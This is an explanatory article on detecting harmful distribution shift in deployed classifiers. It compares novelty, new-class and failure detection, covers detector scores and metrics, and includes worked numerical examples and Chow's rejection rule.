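# Separating harmful from harmless distribution shift in deployed anomaly detection

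## Distribution shift, model errors and what a detector does

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list, such as "fracture" or "no fracture" for an X-ray. Developers fit it to labelled examples, the training data, and then measure its error rate on further examples from the same source. The measured rate is a fair estimate of later performance only while new inputs come from that source, and after deployment they often don't. For example, a hospital may buy a new scanner, winter may come, or an object may appear that belongs to none of the listed classes. Distribution shift is a change in which the inputs and their correct labels no longer follow the probability distribution that produced the training data. Inputs that do follow the training distribution are called in-distribution, or familiar.

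A classifier returns a label from its list for any input, so it gives no warning of its own when the input is unlike its training data. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) observes that machine-learning systems therefore tend to fail silently. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits. It labelled the noise as digits, with an average probability of 91%.

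An anomaly detector is a component that runs beside the classifier and supplies the missing alarm. Most detectors combine a scoring function, which turns each input into a single number, with a rule that compares the number with a threshold. The simplest score comes from the classifier's own output. The last layer of a neural network produces one number per class, $z_1, \dots, z_C$, and the softmax function converts these into probabilities that sum to one:

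$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{z_j}}$$

The largest of these probabilities is the maximum softmax probability, or MSP. If a three-class network produces 4, 1 and 0 for an image, the MSP is 0.94; if it produces 1.5, 1 and 0, the MSP is 0.55. With the threshold at 0.7, the first image passes and the second sets off the alarm. Raising the threshold catches more errors but also rejects more correct labels. Other scores measure how far an input lies from the training examples in the network's internal representation. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) combines such a distance with MSP, which it still treats as the standard baseline ten years after Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it.

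The response to an alarm depends on the system. The classifier can abstain. Shin and Kim describe deployed vision models that accept confident predictions automatically and withhold the rest. Engineers judge this arrangement by coverage (the share of inputs the model answers) and selective risk (its error rate on those). The system can also pass the input to a person, or the owners can retrain the model on newer data or withdraw it. Sending one doubtful X-ray to a radiologist takes a few minutes, while withdrawing the model deprives the hospital of everything the model was doing, so a detector that is good enough for the first purpose may raise far too many false alarms for the second. Missed alarms also do harm. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a fire and smoke detector, which must catch real fires but stay quiet for fog and steam,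 because users lose trust in it if false alarms are frequent.

### Kinds of shift

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, $P(x)$, that leaves $P(y \mid x)$, the probability of each label given the input, unchanged. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for detectors, gives the example of a blurry photograph of a dog. The blur is new, but "dog" is still the correct label.

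Semantic shift occurs when a classifier receives inputs whose correct label is not one it can output. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a frog shown to a classifier that knows only cats and dogs. The output has to be wrong because the classifier has no label for frogs.

The line between covariate and semantic shift is less clear than the formulas suggest. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, imagine a classifier trained only on dogs and vehicles. A cat belongs to neither class, so it is a semantic shift. But if the network has learned to separate animals from vehicles, a cat is just an unusual animal and the shift is covariate. The type of shift therefore depends on which classes one takes the classifier to have learned, which cannot be determined from the images alone.

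Benign and harmful describe something else, namely what a change does to a particular model. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, make this exact. Write $R_S(f)$ for the expected error of model $f$ on data like its training data, $R_T(f)$ for its expected error on the new data, and $\varepsilon$ for a tolerance that the owner chooses in advance. The shift is harmful if

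$$R_T(f) > R_S(f) + \varepsilon$$

and benign otherwise. They trained a small network on clean handwritten digits, set the tolerance at ten percentage points of error, and then distorted the test images. Blurring the digits along a random direction, or drawing a zigzag across them, did not consistently push the error past the tolerance. Sliding the digits to another part of the frame did. To a human eye, as they remark, the sliding is arguably the mildest distortion of the three, which is a fair warning against judging harm by looking at the pictures.

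The same distortion can also change from benign to harmful as it grows. Guérin and colleagues brightened the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, and measured a network's accuracy on them. Accuracy was 93.7% on the originals, 80.4% at a brightness factor of two, 55.2% at three and 37.9% at four. Whether the 13.3-point drop at a factor of two is harmful depends on the owner's tolerance. An owner who tolerates a drop of 15 points would call the shift benign, and one who tolerates only ten would call it harmful.

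Whether a shift is covariate or semantic therefore doesn't determine whether it is harmful or benign. The same covariate shift can be harmful to one model and benign to another. Even semantic shift can be benign in this sense. If 50 frogs turn up among 10,000 cats and dogs, the classifier gets all 50 wrong, but its overall error rises by at most half a percentage point. Much of the disagreement over detectors is about whether such mistakes matter even when they barely change the overall error.

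### One input or a whole batch

The appropriate response to an alarm depends on whether it concerns one input or many. An input-level alarm concerns a single input, such as one image, while a batch-level alarm concerns a collection of inputs or a continuing stream. Abstaining and asking a person are responses to input-level alarms because they act on one case at a time. Retraining and withdrawal affect the whole model, so a single odd image doesn't justify either.

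Some changes can be detected only in a batch of inputs. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated a problem with two classes in which the share of one class falls from 70% to 30%. Only the proportions change, and each input still looks like earlier ones, so a detector that examines inputs one by one can't detect the shift. The shift was benign when the classes were far apart, because a good classifier could still separate them, but a change in the proportions could raise the error noticeably when the classes largely overlapped. Conversely, a single image of an unknown object can matter a great deal to the person relying on its label, yet have almost no effect on an average over thousands of images.

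Guérin and colleagues suggest that the term "out-of-distribution" is clearest when applied to a batch, so that a set of images is out-of-distribution if the model's accuracy on it falls below a fixed level. They add that most detector research addresses a different problem. Two papers from 2026 directly address the problem Guérin and colleagues describe. In *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues test a whole unlabelled batch at once and return one verdict. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) presents a stream monitor that limits the probability of a false alarm, as Podkopaev and Ramdas had done for models whose correct labels arrive later.

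A batch-level alarm also does not identify the cause of the shift. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes changes in the population from faults in the pipeline that prepares the model's inputs. Either can produce the same shift in the data. If customers have changed, retraining may help. If a software update has corrupted a column of the table, the column needs to be repaired, because retraining on the corrupted data would build the fault into the next model.

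### How to measure a detector

Two rates describe a detector at a given threshold. The detection rate is the share flagged among inputs that should be flagged, and the false alarm rate is the share flagged among inputs that should pass. Moving the threshold raises or lowers both together. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate over all thresholds, and AUROC is the area under it.

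AUROC is also the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, as Hendrycks and Gimpel explain. For example, if the score is MSP and a classifier labels four images correctly, with MSPs of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.50, and two wrongly, with MSPs of 0.70 and 0.40, there are eight pairs of one correct and one wrong label. The correct label has the higher MSP in every pair except 0.50 and 0.70, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 87.5%. AUROC is 50% for a score that ranks at random and 100% for a perfect ranking.

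AUROC averages over thresholds, so it does not show how a detector behaves at the threshold its owner has picked. Researchers therefore also report the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate (FPR@95), but this can be a rate of missed alarms in one paper and of false alarms in another. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) treats familiar images as positive, so its FPR@95 is the share of unfamiliar images the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones. Zhang and colleagues treat unfamiliar images as positive, so their FPR@95 is the share of familiar images flagged when the detector catches 95% of unfamiliar ones. Averly and Chao, in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, use "false positive" for an input that the classifier gets wrong and the detector accepts.

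The rarity of errors is a bigger problem than terminology. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that AUROC is a poor guide when positives are far scarcer than negatives. Suppose a classifier errs on 100 of 10,000 inputs, and a detector catches 95% of the errors with a false alarm rate of 5%. It flags 95 errors and 495 of the 9,900 correctly classified inputs. About five in six alarms are false, even though the detector's rates are good, because errors are rare.

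All these measures require first deciding which inputs count as positive. Hendrycks and Gimpel used MSP for two tasks, detecting inputs the classifier had mislabelled and detecting inputs from a different distribution. It reached 93% AUROC for detecting errors on CIFAR-10 and 95% for telling CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes. However, the same input can be positive for one task and negative for the other.

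### The four cases

If a classifier labelled every familiar input correctly and every unfamiliar input wrongly, detecting unfamiliar inputs would be the same as detecting errors. Disputes arise over familiar inputs that the classifier gets wrong and unfamiliar inputs that it gets right. Guérin and colleagues' network mislabelled an unaltered test picture of a frog, but still recognised a cat at four times the normal brightness. Existing detectors react to unfamiliar inputs even when the classifier gets them right. When Yang and colleagues zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, the classifier's label did not change, but the ranking of the photograph's scores from two recent detectors fell by 38.4% and 39.6%.

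How much the two disputed cases matter depends on how common they are. Suppose a classifier receives 10,000 images, of which 8,000 are familiar, 1,500 show known classes in a new style (such as drawings when the training data contained photographs), and 500 show objects from new classes.

| Images | Number | Labelled correctly | Labelled wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 8,000 | 7,600 | 400 |
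| Known classes, new style | 1,500 | 1,200 | 300 |
| New classes | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Total | 10,000 | 8,800 | 1,200 |

Even with a flawless detector, the owner would still have to choose what it should flag. Novelty detection targets anything that differs from the training data, new-class detection targets only inputs that belong to no known class, and failure detection targets inputs that the classifier gets wrong, whatever the reason.

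| Perfect detector | Images flagged | Errors caught | Correct labels rejected | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 2,000 | 800 | 1,200 | 400 of 8,000 (5.0%) |
| New-class | 500 | 500 | 0 | 700 of 9,500 (7.4%) |
| Failure | 1,200 | 1,200 | 0 | 0 of 8,800 |

Each of the three detectors has an AUROC of 100% and no false alarms when measured against its own target. When measured against errors, the perfect novelty detector misses a third of them and rejects 1,200 of the 8,800 correct labels, a false alarm rate of 13.6%. The new-class detector rejects no correct labels but misses 700 errors.

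The failure detector does better in this comparison partly because the table counts errors. An owner who wants to add classes to the model, a use that Yang and colleagues mention for new-class detection, needs the 500 images of new objects. The failure detector would flag 1,200 images, with those 500 mixed in with 700 images of classes the model already has.

The figures for the novelty detector also depend on how well the classifier handles the new style. If the classifier makes 1,350 errors on the 1,500 new-style images, the same detector, flagging the same 2,000 images, catches 1,850 of 2,250 errors and rejects only 150 correct labels. If the classifier handles the new style as well as it handles familiar images, making 75 errors, the detector catches 575 of 975 errors and rejects 1,425 correct labels. Averly and Chao conclude that rejecting every change of style amounts to assuming a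 classifier that is perfect on familiar data and fails on every new style, while accepting every change of style amounts to assuming one that makes no mistakes on known classes. Real classifiers fall somewhere between, and where each one falls has to be measured.

An alarm for the whole batch would instead depend on the rise in error rate across the 10,000 images. The rate is 5% on familiar images and 12% on the full batch, a rise of seven points. The alarm would go off with a tolerance of five points but not with a tolerance of ten. In either case, it would not identify any of the 1,200 mislabelled images.

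Researchers have given five answers to the question of what should set off the alarm:

1. Anything unfamiliar should, whether or not the classifier happens to label it correctly.
2. Likely errors should, whatever caused them, which is the position of Guérin and colleagues and of Averly and Chao.
3. New classes alone should, so that a blurred dog passes and a frog does not.
4. A fall in overall performance beyond a stated tolerance should, and every smaller change should go unremarked, as Podkopaev and Ramdas argue.
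5. Each kind of trouble should have an alarm of its own, with its own score and threshold, as in the scheme of Li and colleagues, where one score tests whether an input is familiar and another whether the label deserves trust.

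## The case for flagging anything unfamiliar

A developer has no measured error rate for inputs from outside the training distribution, however well the model did on the test set. Supporters of novelty detection consider this reason enough to raise an alarm. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) state in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* that a classifier should not label inputs from a distribution absent from its training, and that a reliable one should mark every such input as "unknown".

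The argument claims only that nobody knows how likely the label is to be wrong. Whether that justifies an alarm depends on how much harm a wrong label does compared with the burden of checking it. Suppose a hospital considers a wrong label 20 times as bad as having a radiologist take a second look. The second look is then worthwhile whenever the chance of error exceeds 5%. For an X-ray from the usual scanner, the hospital can compare the measured error rate with 5%. For an X-ray from an unknown scanner, it has no measured rate, so it needs some other reason to think the chance of error is below 5% before it accepts the label. If errors do little harm and second looks take a lot of time, not knowing the error rate is a poor reason to interrupt anyone. The argument also stops applying to a particular change once the model has been tested on it. If the hospital tests the model on 1,000 labelled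 images from the new scanner and finds the usual error rate, it no longer has this reason to flag such images, even though they still differ from the training data.

### One alarm for new classes and new styles

In *Generalized ODIN*, Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020) put this view in probabilistic form by adding a variable $d$ to the classification problem. It equals $d_{in}$ for inputs from the training distribution and $d_{out}$ for all others. A cartoon of a known animal and a photograph of an unknown one both count as $d_{out}$. They use one variable for both because, they say, a model generally cannot tell the two cases apart.

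An ordinary softmax classifier has $d_{in}$ built in as an assumption. The probability it reports for class $y$ is

$$p(y \mid d_{in}, x) = \frac{p(y, d_{in} \mid x)}{p(d_{in} \mid x)}$$

and this can be high even when both numbers on the right are tiny. In their example, an input has a probability of only 0.1 of being familiar, and a probability of 0.09 of being both familiar and a member of the top class. The classifier reports 0.09/0.1, or 90% confidence.

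Hsu and colleagues build the division into the network. The output for class $i$ becomes $f_i(x) = h_i(x)/g(x)$, where two branches of the network compute $h_i$ and $g$ from the same internal features. Developers train the network on familiar data in the usual way, and at deployment they use the largest $h_i$, without dividing by $g$, as the familiarity score. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that $h_i$ is not guaranteed to behave like $p(y, d_{in} \mid x)$, but they expect the network's structure to encourage this, and they test whether it does.

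Their most informative test used DomainNet, which contains images of 345 object classes in several visual styles. They trained a classifier on photographs of 173 classes and then measured how well each score separated familiar photographs from other images. The figures are AUROCs in percent.

| Test images | What is new | MSP | Generalized ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of the other 172 classes | Class | 75.1 | 69.8 |
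| Sketches of the 173 training classes | Style | 75.5 | 84.5 |
| Sketches of the other classes | Both | 81.8 | 89.1 |
| Quick drawings of the training classes | Style | 78.8 | 96.9 |

A sketch of a known class counts as a case to detect here, whichever label the classifier gives it. Hsu and colleagues argue only for rejecting low-confidence predictions on new styles, which is a weaker position. Their new score detects changes of style far better than MSP does, but it detects photographs of new classes somewhat worse. An owner who installed it mainly to catch unknown objects would get most of the alarms from drawings of known ones.

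### Monitoring without a classifier

The argument so far assumes a classifier whose labels might be wrong, but many monitoring systems have no classifier. *AP-OOD* (2026), a paper on detectors for text and audio, observes that engineers can record plenty of sound from machines running without defects but cannot always assemble a large and varied set of unfamiliar examples. A detector built from such recordings has no list of classes, so failure detection has no errors to predict and new-class detection has no known classes to compare with. The detector can only test whether a new sound differs from the recordings. The same holds for a clinic that has thousands of scans of healthy patients but too few of any one disease to train a classifier.

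Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024) extend the point to imaging equipment in *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* A change in image noise can mean that a sensor is failing, and the engineer responsible wants to know this regardless of which program reads the image afterwards. They object to defining detectors by one classifier's errors, as Averly and Chao do, because the criteria for rejecting the same data would then vary with the classifier. Such a detector also requires a well-trained classifier, which an engineer who only wants to find the shift may not have.

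Viviers and colleagues' own detector, CovariateFlow, needs no labels. A Gaussian blur splits each image into a smooth part $x_L$, with broad shapes and shading, and a remainder $x_H = x - x_L$, with fine detail and noise. A normalizing flow, a network that computes exact probability densities through a chain of reversible transformations, learns $p(x_H \mid x_L)$ from normal images. An image scores as abnormal when its fine detail is improbable given its smooth part. Because earlier flows often gave unfamiliar images a higher density than familiar ones, the score also includes a measure of how steeply the density changes around the image. They tested the detector on standard image sets and artificially degraded copies of them.

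The case for flagging anything unfamiliar is strongest for the factory and the sensor, where the alternatives are unavailable. It is weaker for a hospital's fracture classifier, because the hospital can check its predictions against later diagnoses. Even in the factory, some differences don't matter. A new microphone changes the recording without any fault in the machine, so some developers train anomaly detectors to ignore such changes.

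### Scoring by distance

Most novelty detectors for neural networks assume that unfamiliar inputs land far from the training data in the network's internal features, usually the numbers in its second-to-last layer. Write $f(x)$ for this list of numbers. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measure the distance in four steps:

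1. Run every training input through the trained network and store its features.
2. Compute the mean $\hat\mu_c$ of the features of each class $c$.
3. Compute one covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma$, shared by all classes, from the deviations of the features from their class means.
4. For a new input, compute the distance to each class mean and keep the smallest.

The score is the negative of that smallest squared distance:

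$$M(x) = \max_c \; -\left(f(x) - \hat\mu_c\right)^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1} \left(f(x) - \hat\mu_c\right)$$

This is the Mahalanobis distance. Multiplying by $\hat\Sigma^{-1}$ gives less weight to deviations in directions where the training features vary widely. The detector flags the input if $M(x)$ falls below a threshold.

The formula treats each class as a Gaussian cloud, all of the same shape. Sun and colleagues ran a statistical test on real features and found that they were not Gaussian. Their alternative, the k-nearest-neighbour score, drops the assumption. They scale each feature list to length one, $z = f(x)/\lVert f(x) \rVert$, and store the scaled lists $z_i$ of the training inputs. For a new input with scaled features $z^*$ they sort the stored lists by their distance to $z^*$ and take the distance to the $k$-th closest:

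$$r_k(z^*) = \lVert z^* - z_{(k)} \rVert_2$$

An input counts as unfamiliar if $r_k$ exceeds a threshold. The threshold is chosen so that a high share of familiar data, typically 95%, passes, and setting it requires no unfamiliar data.

In tests of one CIFAR-10 network on five sets of unfamiliar images at that threshold, the nearest-neighbour score wrongly accepted 29% of the images on average, the Mahalanobis score 38% and MSP 58%. The Mahalanobis score varied much more across the five sets, accepting between 6% and 84%, compared with 19% to 48% for the nearest-neighbour score. Hsu and colleagues also found the Mahalanobis score erratic on DomainNet, where they tuned nothing on unfamiliar data. Its AUROC was 99.8% on random noise but only 59.5% on sketches of known classes and 53.6% on photographs of new ones.

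Both scores treat every kind of distance alike. Suppose a classifier separates cats from dogs with two internal features. Training cats centre on (4, 0) and dogs on (−4, 0), and within each class the first feature has variance 4 and the second has variance 1. The classifier answers "cat" whenever the first feature is positive. A pencil drawing of a cat lands at (4, 3) and a photograph of a fox at (4, −3), so the classifier calls both of them cats, which is correct for the drawing but wrong for the fox.

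The drawing and the fox each have a squared Mahalanobis distance of $0^2/4 + 3^2/1 = 9$ to the cat mean and 25 to the dog mean, so both score −9. An odd photograph of a cat at (7, 0) is also three units from the cat mean, but its squared Mahalanobis distance is only $3^2/4 = 2.25$. If the features are Gaussian, about 95% of familiar images have a squared distance below 6, so a threshold of −6 passes the odd photograph and flags the drawing and the fox.

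The nearest-neighbour score also ties the drawing and the fox. Scaled to length one, the drawing sits at (0.8, 0.6) and the fox at (0.8, −0.6). Suppose the three closest training cats sit at (0.96, 0.28), (1, 0) and (0.96, −0.28). The drawing's distances to them are 0.36, 0.63 and 0.89, and the fox's are 0.89, 0.63 and 0.36. With $k = 2$, the score is the distance to the second-closest cat, which is 0.63 for both. No threshold on either score can therefore pass the drawing and flag the fox. Someone who holds that unfamiliarity alone justifies an alarm would consider this the right result.

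Developers can also use unfamiliar inputs to add classes to a deployed model, the kind of continual learning Yang and colleagues mention. The Mahalanobis score allows this without retraining the network. Once people have labelled some examples of a new class, Lee and colleagues compute the mean of the examples' features, average the class's covariance into the shared matrix with weight $1/(C+1)$, where $C$ is the number of existing classes, and assign new inputs to the nearest mean. A developer who wants a more robust model would also want the pencil drawing, since its style is missing from the training data. But this justifies saving a copy of the input for later, not withholding the label or calling a person.

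### Do the scores measure familiarity?

In the example, the fox's features landed away from those of the training cats, but Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that nothing guarantees this. Training rewards a classifier for features that separate its own classes, so a cat-and-dog classifier may not learn a feature that separates cats from foxes. A distance score measures whether the features are atypical, and MSP measures whether the classifier is uncertain between its labels, but neither measures the probability that the input came from a different distribution. The peer-reviewed version, *Position*, appeared at ICML in 2025.

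Their simplest experiment shows the failure clearly. They trained a network on three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, and it reached 95% accuracy. When they gave it images of dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats, and the Mahalanobis score separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of 53.7%, hardly better than guessing. Another small network, trained on cars and trucks, labelled dogs as trucks as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

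Uncertainty can also mislead in the opposite direction, by being high on familiar data. Many photographs in ImageNet, the standard collection with 1,000 classes, show several objects, so more than one label is correct. Classifiers are uncertain about these images although they come from the training distribution. When Li, Lu and colleagues tested how well scores based on the classifier's outputs separated them from images of new classes, the AUROC was only about 60%.

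Larger networks reduce the problem but do not remove it. Averaged over three sets of unfamiliar images and 14 networks trained or pre-trained on large image collections, MSP accepted 66.5% of the unfamiliar images at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones. On ImageNet-OOD, the set of new classes that Yang and colleagues assembled, the share fell from 83% for the smallest network to 56% for the largest. Results were worse for a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. When the sentences came from image captions instead of its usual sources, the four output-based scores accepted at least 95% of them.

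Li, Lu and colleagues estimated how much of the failure better scoring could fix by training a linear classifier on features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, information that no deployed detector has. They treat this "oracle" classifier's errors as irreducible. For the largest network on ImageNet-OOD, those errors still accounted for just over five points of AUROC. Much of the remaining gap came from irrelevant features. Restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the directions that best separated familiar from unfamiliar images raised its AUROC by more than ten points on average, but the best directions for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others. An owner who doesn't know which unfamiliar images will appear therefore can't choose the best directions in advance.

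Calling the oracle's errors "irreducible" is too strong, because a curved boundary through the same features could separate images that a straight one cannot. At five points of error, the features of large networks contain most of the necessary information, but the detector has no way to identify which part matters. This defect is more limited than the one in the airplane, cat and truck network, where the distinguishing features were largely missing.

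Several fixes failed or had drawbacks. Li, Lu and colleagues used outlier exposure, which trains a network to be uncertain on a set of outside images. Detection of new classes improved on most tests, but accuracy on familiar classes in altered images fell by more than ten points. They also gave a classifier of keyboards and porcupines an extra "other" class, trained on cups and skyscrapers. It labelled bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than cups.

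A model of the training data itself might seem to avoid all this, since it estimates the density $p_{in}(x)$ directly and needs no classifier. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, had already pointed out that low density fails as a test in deep learning, and argued that the principled quantity is a likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule shows why. The probability that $x$ is unfamiliar depends on

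$$\frac{p_{out}(x)}{p_{in}(x)}$$

and the density of the training data supplies only the denominator. Li, Lu and colleagues give an example in one dimension. Familiar values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and unfamiliar values one with mean 2 and the same variance. The exact model of the familiar data, centred on 0, ranks values by their distance from 0 and achieves an AUROC of 85.5%. A badly wrong model, centred far below zero, ranks values simply by size and achieves 92.1%. Had the unfamiliar values centred on −2 instead, the same wrong model would have scored 7.9%. A better model of normal data thus isn't necessarily a better detector, and this matters for factories and clinics, where a model of normal data is all there is.

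*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026), an independent researcher's preprint, largely supports this argument. Across 19 settings with text, documents and images, a linear classifier trained on labelled examples of the held-out class separated it from familiar data with AUROCs between 87% and 100%, and no detector fitted to familiar data alone matched it. The gap varied widely. For newsgroup posts about Macintosh hardware, the classifier reached 88% and the detectors 51 to 60%. For office memos, the classifier reached 98.5% and the detectors 91 to 94%, which is good enough for many uses.

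Balachandran adds that some bad results have a simpler cause. One detector scored an AUROC of 32.6% on the memos, far below guessing. The network had trained on memos, and memos were among the examples that defined "familiar" for the detector, so it correctly ranked them as familiar and the benchmark counted this as failure. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained, the score rose to 91.1%. This flaw can't explain the airplane, cat and truck result, because no dogs were in that training data. A check of 24 standard pairs of datasets raised suspicion about only one, CIFAR-10 images tested against a CIFAR-100 classifier, which Balachandran attributes to real similarity between the two datasets.

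Li, Lu and colleagues mostly criticize the detection methods, but they also question the goal of detecting changes in style. Developers design networks and alter training images so that predictions stay the same under changes such as an object moving within the image. Using those predictions to detect such changes works against that design. For images from another hospital, Li, Lu and colleagues would generally prefer a model that handles them well to a detector that flags them.

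### Where the training distribution ends

Flagging anything unfamiliar also requires a boundary that the data alone don't determine. Every new photograph differs from every training photograph, so a rule that took "different" literally would flag them all. Li, Lu and colleagues conclude that the user has to define what counts as out-of-distribution. They imagine a training set with 1,000 dog breeds and ten cat breeds, and a model that tracks how often each breed occurs. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, the model treats any dog as 100 times less probable than any cat, because the dogs are spread over more breeds. It would then rank ordinary dogs as more novel than cats. A detector meant to find other animals should model only the two species.

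Even careful labelling leaves doubtful cases. ImageNet has a class "lakeside", and the larger collection ImageNet comes from has a class "basin". Yang and colleagues found that many images of the two are indistinguishable. "Violin" and "viola" are also hard to tell apart, as are "scuba diver" and "aqualung", since nearly every picture in the last two classes shows a diver wearing the equipment. An earlier benchmark used pastry dough as an unfamiliar class even though "dough" was one of the 1,000 training classes. Yang and colleagues spent 20 hours selecting 637 classes that people could tell apart from the training classes, and another six hours removing mislabelled images.

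Researchers also disagree about the kinds of difference. Viviers and colleagues define semantic and covariate shift by spatial frequency instead of by class. In a semantic shift, the smooth part of the images changes but the distribution of fine detail given the smooth part does not, and a covariate shift is the reverse. Adding the same brightness to every pixel of a dog photograph changes only the smooth part, so their definition counts it as a semantic shift even though the photograph still shows a dog.

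Without a classifier, the person who collects the normal data decides which changes the detector flags, sometimes without noticing. If engineers record a pump only in summer, the detector will flag the sound of cold oil in January as readily as a cracked bearing. Recording for a full year changes what it flags, even if the engineers keep the same score and set the threshold the same way.

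## The case for flagging likely errors

People can disagree about whether an X-ray from a new scanner still belongs to the training distribution, but once a radiologist has read it, they have much less room to disagree about whether the classifier got it right. Guérin and colleagues build their case on this difference. Developers put a detector beside a safety-critical classifier to stop wrong predictions before the rest of the system acts on them, so they should judge the detector by whether it flags those predictions and lets the correct ones through.

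Write $f(x)$ for the classifier's label and $\Omega(x)$ for the correct one. Guérin and colleagues define the scope of the model as the set of inputs it gets right:

$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

"Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need" defines out-of-model-scope detection as flagging every input outside $\mathcal{D}_f$, the set of inputs the classifier gets right, and nothing inside it. The paper treats novelty detection as a proxy for this task, based on the belief that a network is right on exactly the inputs that resemble its training data. A proxy makes sense when the target is hard to measure, but researchers have labelled test images and can run the classifier to see which ones it gets wrong.

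Flagging likely errors requires few changes to an existing detector. A developer can keep the Mahalanobis score and evaluate it on how well it flags the classifier's errors. The fitting data should leave out the few training images that the classifier itself mislabels (127 of 50,000 for one CIFAR-10 network), so that the detector doesn't learn them as examples of safe inputs. Removing them raised the share of errors that one detector caught from 75% to 77%.

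*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) argues for the same target by holding researchers to their stated aims. Researchers who study unfamiliar inputs, misclassified inputs, selective classification or uncertainty often say they aim to catch a classifier's failures in real use. Those who study unfamiliar inputs then test whether their scores pick out "outliers", a label that does not depend on the classifier. Jaeger and colleagues give the example of a classifier that tells apes from bears and receives an ape of a breed missing from its training data. Calling this ape an outlier is a matter of taste, but anyone can check whether the classifier answered "ape". The paper exempts anomaly detection without a classifier, as with the machine recordings in the previous section.

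However, a prediction can be clearly labeled a failure only when the correct label is clear. Guérin and colleagues show a photograph of a dog at four times its normal brightness and ask whether it still counts as a dog. They use this example to criticize novelty detection, but the same ambiguity makes it unclear whether the classifier has failed under their own definition.

### Rival targets as special cases

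Averly and Chao give each test input a target $z$, which is $+1$ if the classifier's prediction $f(x)$ matches the correct label $y$ and $-1$ otherwise. Inputs from new classes always get $-1$. Familiar inputs and known classes in a new style get either value, depending on whether the model classifies them correctly. The other targets differ from this one only in the values they assign to particular groups of inputs, so one can work out what would have to be true of the classifier for them to match.

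| What the detector should flag | Where it departs from flagging errors | Same target if |
|---|---|---|
| Everything unfamiliar | Passes errors on familiar inputs; flags correct labels on new styles | The model is always right on familiar inputs and always wrong on new styles |
| New classes only | Passes errors on familiar inputs and on new styles | The model is always right on both |
| New classes and errors on familiar inputs | Has no rule for new styles | No input in a new style arrives |

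In the earlier example of 10,000 images, a perfect novelty detector disagrees with a perfect failure detector on 1,600 images, and a perfect new-class detector disagrees with it on 700. Training the classifier better reduces the 700, because if it made no mistakes on known classes, the failure detector would flag only new classes. Better training increases the 1,600, because the novelty detector still rejects the drawings that the classifier learns to label correctly.

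Averly and Chao also set the threshold so that 95% of correctly classified familiar inputs pass, rather than the usual 95% of all familiar inputs. Familiar inputs that the classifier gets wrong tend to have lower scores, so this threshold is higher and rejects more images of new classes. Most of the extra familiar images it rejects are ones the classifier got wrong.

The derivation shows that the other targets are poor ways to filter errors unless the classifier is extreme. It is not an argument against using them for another purpose, such as collecting images of new classes.

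### Chow's rule

The theory of when a classifier should decline to answer is older than neural networks. Chow (1957) studied machines that read printed characters and treated recognition as a statistical decision, with a weight for each kind of error, for a rejection and for a correct reading. The result became known as Chow's rule. Suppose a wrong label costs 1, a correct one costs nothing, and a rejection costs $c$. Answering with class $y$ has an expected cost of $1 - p(y \mid x)$, which is lowest for the most probable class. Rejecting is the better choice when even that cost is at least $c$:

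$$\text{reject } x \text{ if } \max_y \, p(y \mid x) \le 1 - c$$

The hospital that considered a wrong label 20 times as bad as a second look has $c = 0.05$, so the classifier should answer only when its top class has a probability above 95%. The value of $c$ may also vary from input to input, as in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). For instance, it could be higher at night if a second look takes longer then.

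*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two classes and $c = 0.2$. The classifier answers "positive" when the probability of the positive class is above 0.8, answers "negative" when it is below 0.2, and rejects in between. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same answer, so the classifier only has to learn which side of each threshold an input falls on, which is easier than learning its exact probability.

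Some owners would rather fix a target error rate than set a penalty for rejections. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) proves that the best rule in this case has the same form, accepting inputs whose conditional risk (the expected loss of the classifier's answer on that input) lies below a threshold. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) shows that thresholding a ratio of two densities can produce the same decisions, provided the ratio falls as the conditional risk rises. The familiarity ratio, $p_{out}(x)/p_{in}(x)$, has no such link to the model's loss.

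### Grading a classifier together with its score

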